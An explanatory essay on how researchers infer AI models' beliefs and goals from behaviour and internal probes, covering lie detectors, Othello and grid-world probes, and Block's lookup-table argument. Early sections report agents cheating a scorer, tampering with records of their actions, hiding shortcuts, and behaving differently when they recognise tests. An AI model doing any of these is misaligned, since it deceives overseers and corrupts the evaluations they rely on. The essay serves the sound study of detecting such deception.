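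The model's silence could also have more than one explanation. It might have learned to conceal shortcuts from whoever was checking, or only to avoid phrases that had lowered its reward. Smith and colleagues faced the same question about the model that wrote critical summaries of loan applications. Testers could put the silent model in a situation where mentioning a shortcut would help it, for example because a colleague needed to know how it got a result. A model that only avoided certain phrases might disclose the shortcut in other words, whereas one that wanted to conceal it would have a reason to mislead the colleague.

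There is better reason to trust the reasoning in METR's transcripts. The agents wrote openly about cheating and about tampering with the records of their actions, and METR saw no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, so its models may not have learned to adjust it for a grader. The agents' actions also matched what they wrote. They wrote that seeing a flag would disqualify them, and they steered newcomers away from the flags.

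It is harder to draw conclusions from what a model doesn't write than from what it does. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to evade detection by humans. This is somewhat reassuring, because the agents freely discussed deceiving the scorer and so would probably have mentioned a wish to evade humans too. But Levine notes that new models can increasingly reason without writing anything out. For such a model, a transcript that doesn't mention a motive is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

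A model's account of itself is one more kind of behaviour to interpret. It deserves more weight when training hasn't rewarded or penalised its content, and when it correctly predicts what the model does next.

### Models that recognise tests

All these experiments are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. A model that behaves well in every test may want to behave well in general, or only when it thinks someone is testing it. The detector that Williams and colleagues used could easily distinguish conventional tests from real conversations, so a model's inputs often contain enough information to tell them apart. AISI cites models' increasing awareness of evaluations as one reason to be cautious about its sabotage results.

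Models don't always behave better when they believe their environment is simulated. Anthropic ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning, and in every case only after stating that their environment was simulated. This belief gives a model a reason to behave well if it thinks an examiner is watching, but the model may also see no reason to hold back if it thinks nobody real can be hurt.

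The newer models' lower rate of harmful actions may mean that they care more about the people they could harm. They may also have recognised that they were being tested and behaved better because of it. If they harm people only when they think those people are simulated, they might be safer in the real world than in the test.

Anthropic is cautious about this last explanation because its replay was a simulation, so the models were right when they said it was. Their statements would be more informative if we also knew in how many runs a model said this and then did no harm. If models say it in nearly every run, we would expect them to say it before attacks too.

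Testers could go further by varying how artificial the same scenario looks and recording what the models say and do. Suppose a model stopped calling its environment simulated when the scenario looked more realistic. If it also stopped attacking, its belief about the simulation probably affected its choice. If it kept attacking and gave a different justification, what it had said about simulation was probably not why it had been attacking.

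## Whether a system's internal states settle the matter

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly without anything inside it that resembles thought. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as good as an intelligent person's because intelligent people wrote all of them.

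Nobody could build this machine. If a judge could choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, the machine would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries for its twentieth reply alone. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. If it has no thoughts, then having thoughts depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. A behaviourist might reply that the machine's intelligence is really its programmers', but that answer relies on the machine's history as well as its behaviour.

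The example also suggests looking inside a system for states that each affect many replies. A person's belief that it will rain affects what she says about umbrellas, picnics and the roads. In Block's machine, each reply has its own table entry, so changing one entry changes only one reply. Someone could discover this by editing the table, but not by talking to the machine.

### Reading a state and changing it

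A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes numbers called activations. Researchers can record all of these numbers. To look for beliefs, they run many true and false sentences through a language model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart using only the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations must carry information that separates the groups.

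A probe may extract information from a model's activations that has no role in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster predicts accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle goes on buying shares according to his own bad forecasts, so nobody would say that he believes the reversed ones.

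To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change an activation and observe the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that had learned to play Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Using probes, the researchers could identify from the network's activations which disc was on each square. When they changed the activations for one square from the pattern for a black disc to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves consistent with a white disc there.

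Interventions can also test how far a change spreads. Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which no single edit to Block's table could do. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed more than one reply, but it changed less than a new belief normally would in a person.

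The Othello network also shows how internal evidence can favour a specific attribution when behaviour can't. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that probes for "black" and "white" discs give very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". A disc that stays black is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. A network that tracks ownership would therefore change how it represents that disc each turn, while one that tracks colour wouldn't, but both could make the same moves.

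### Looking for a signal of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed for reading a model's beliefs. They trained probes on simple sentences about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". It rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent when they added the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data.

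The first probes did worse than guessing, which would have scored about 50 per cent. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that models have one signal that tracks truth in general and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". The table uses invented numbers to show how a probe can confuse the two signals.

| Sentence | General signal | Signal that reverses with "not" | Sum |
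|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can classify them all correctly by adding the signals and labelling positive sums true, but it will then get every negated sentence wrong. Training on both kinds of sentence forces the probe to rely on the general signal. Bürger and colleagues used this finding to build a classifier that distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy and identified more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy.

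*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transfer well between most kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, but fail on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on every kind together performed well again, so a general signal seems to exist alongside narrower ones.

### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

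The first condition, accuracy, requires the state to mark most true sentences as true where the model ought to know the answers, since one reason to attribute beliefs is to explain the model's success. Coherence requires consistent verdicts on related sentences, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, so that researchers can apply it to questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researchers' benefit.

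The last condition is that the model uses the state. Suppose a model recommends a $50 record player over a $75 one to a customer who wants to save money. Researchers then shift the model's internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards representing that claim as false. If the model now recommends the $75 player because it is "cheaper", it was probably using that state.

Accuracy and coherence aren't enough on their own. The unreliable uncle's reversed forecasts are accurate, but he doesn't use them. Coherence is also easy to achieve without accuracy. Collin Burns and colleagues designed a probe that needs no labels and looks for any pattern that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the probes mostly learned to detect the word "not". In the final layer, they gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and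 sentences with it 0.04. Only about half the sentences in each group were true, so the probes' accuracy was 55 per cent.

Use is the hardest condition to test, because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. True beliefs help both a model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them, but the two will say different things. Researchers therefore need some idea of a model's goal to judge whether it is using an internal state as a belief.

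### When "true" and "widely believed" never part

A probe learns to predict the labels that researchers give to sentences. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth or falsehood is settled, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed and easy to verify. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might have found instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". If truth and one of these properties coincide throughout the data, the probe's success supports both equally, and the disjunction problem arises for internal states too. In the same way, reaching the coin supported both of the CoinRun agent's possible goals.

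Better data can rule out some rival interpretations. Popular misconceptions, for example, separate what is true from what most people believe. To separate truth from what scientists accept, researchers would need false sentences that scientists accept today, and nobody knows which those are.

Intervening on internal states doesn't remove the ambiguity either. If a model answers questions using a state that records what scientists accept, changing that state will change its answers. The experiment would show that the model uses the state, but not that the state represents truth.

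von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how often probes track something other than truth. They had three language models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers all followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones followed a prompt to play a character, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

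Another test checked whether the probes detected truth or compliance with instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The probes then compared "(13)", the correct answer in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", a wrong answer in the requested format. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, which suggests they had learned to detect compliance. The remaining probe had scored 0 on a different test.

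Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. The probe scored about 0.98 with both kinds of prompt and 1 on the test of obedience. This is good evidence that separating truth from a known rival in the training data works, but it can't rule out rivals that nobody has thought of. On another model, Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for known rivals but only 0.17 when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt.

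The researchers also had to decide whether the probe should find the beliefs of the assistant or of the character it was playing. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answers in its ordinary role as an assistant, even if it fitted the character. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect users, who hear the same falsehood either way. But it settles by definition whether a model playing a flat-earther still believes that the Earth is round.

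### An agent with a blurred map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written out as text, with "A" for its own position, "G" for the goal and "#" for walls. The model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

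On the smallest grids 97.3 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal, and on the largest 78.7 per cent were. On open floors 100 per cent were optimal, and in the densest mazes 66.6 per cent. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not simply favouring one side as the CoinRun agent had.

The agent also succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door on the way. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour also fits a desire for keys, or a false belief that it needed one.

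Ordinary mistakes are just as ambiguous. An agent that moves away from the goal may not want to reach it, may have planned badly, or may be wrong about where the goal is. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning, and trained probes on them to identify what was in each square. On 11 by 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39.1 per cent. The better probe located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but identified walls less reliably.

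Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on this blurred map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the map. This suggests that the agent often made mistakes because its picture of the grid was inaccurate, not because it had stopped pursuing the goal. The researchers could not have learned this from the record of its moves alone.

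Their own figures weaken the conclusion. On the largest grids, the decoded map accounted for 60.1 per cent of the real mistakes. But of the moves that looked like mistakes on the map, 61.1 per cent were correct on the real grid. An agent that relied on this map should rarely have made such moves, so the probe may have recovered a poor copy of what the agent knew. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. That may reflect the agent's uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

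Another probe looked for plans by predicting up to ten moves all at once, so that it could not work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the written reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activations from after it. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. For the first five moves together, the earlier activations gave the better accuracy, 7.3 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Routes often continue in one direction, so guesses that assumed this would beat 0.1 per cent. Still, the activations seem to have encoded a rough route before the model wrote anything, and to have encoded mainly the next move after the reasoning. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after the reasoning, from 75 to 60 per cent.

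The interventions were less successful. The researchers took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 trials, even when they replaced the activations from which the probe had read the map. Copying all the layers at once changed the move, but only when they did so at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. So the probes found information about the grid, but the experiment did not show that the model used it in the form the probes had read.

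The labels on the probe's map raise the original question again. The agent received only text, and the letter G marked the goal in every grid, so a state that the researchers labelled "goal" might represent the square to be reached or only the position of the letter. Rotating the grid can't show which, because the letter moves with the goal, but adding a second G that doesn't mark a goal might.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

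Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't identify beliefs unless researchers also study behaviour in many contexts. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. A barrister may reason and act in court as though her client is innocent without believing it. A state inside a model could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be an acceptance. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes, whereas an acceptance may change when only the stakes do.

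Friedman and Duede support this with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects with an electric field, which they adjust when another fish's field interferes. Scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They did not realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they observed the fish hunting. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had not revealed. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to know what a system does in its environment to know what to look for inside it. They recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

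The best reply is that observing behaviour in more contexts can't be enough either. Block's machine would pass any hour-long conversation test, however severe, and even the complete policy of the man who eats cake fits opposite goals. Herrmann and Levinstein add that researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but can inspect and change everything inside the models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also point out a practical advantage of examining a model's internals. A single dangerous act might be a mistake that the model is unlikely to repeat, but evidence that it also had a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect another attempt.

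Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, but experiments by Cooney and colleagues suggest that these methods can't yet work without behavioural evidence. To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says, but they can't show that a model does this unless they already have a way to detect lies. Cooney and colleagues got around this problem by training models to reveal hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One model believed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model used the feminine form "allée". This behaviour is part of the reason to think the model had a belief and not just a habit of denial.

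Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told a model to lie. They scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on the specially trained models (0.5 is chance). Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

The two approaches work better together. Researchers could read the same internal state while varying the stakes and keeping the evidence constant. If a model's state for "the bridge will hold" disappeared whenever a collapse would do serious harm, that would suggest acceptance rather than belief. If the state remained but the model chose another route, it may have believed the bridge would hold but judged the risk too great.

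### Which differences show up inside

Internal evidence is most useful for differences in behaviour that nobody has tested, because a frozen network's weights and the program that runs them already determine how it would respond, or the probability of each response. With the model that gives wrong answers only to users called Alice, researchers might find an internal state that responds to the name, activate it in a conversation with someone else, and see the answers become false. But they would have to pick out that state from a vast number of others, and von Klinski and colleagues' results show that a probe may fail in conditions its designers didn't test.

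When a system's behaviour ignores a difference between inputs, researchers can check whether the system has lost the information or kept it without using it. If a picture of a three-legged bird and a picture of a normal one produce identical activations from some layer onwards, the later layers have no information about the extra leg. If the activations still differ in the last layers, some trace of the information remains, as Alzahrani and colleagues found in the image models they tested. Whether such a trace amounts to a belief depends on the theory. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that the system must use the information counts against calling it a belief, while a theory that required only information could allow it.

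Internal evidence cannot settle a hidden difference. The two greenhouse robots share every activation, so a probe must give the same result for both, and any intervention will change their outputs in the same way. Researchers in one greenhouse might train a probe for "A is in the can" and researchers in the other a probe for "B is in the can", but these would be the same probe under two names. If externalism is correct, telling the robots' beliefs apart also requires facts about their surroundings, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* accepts.
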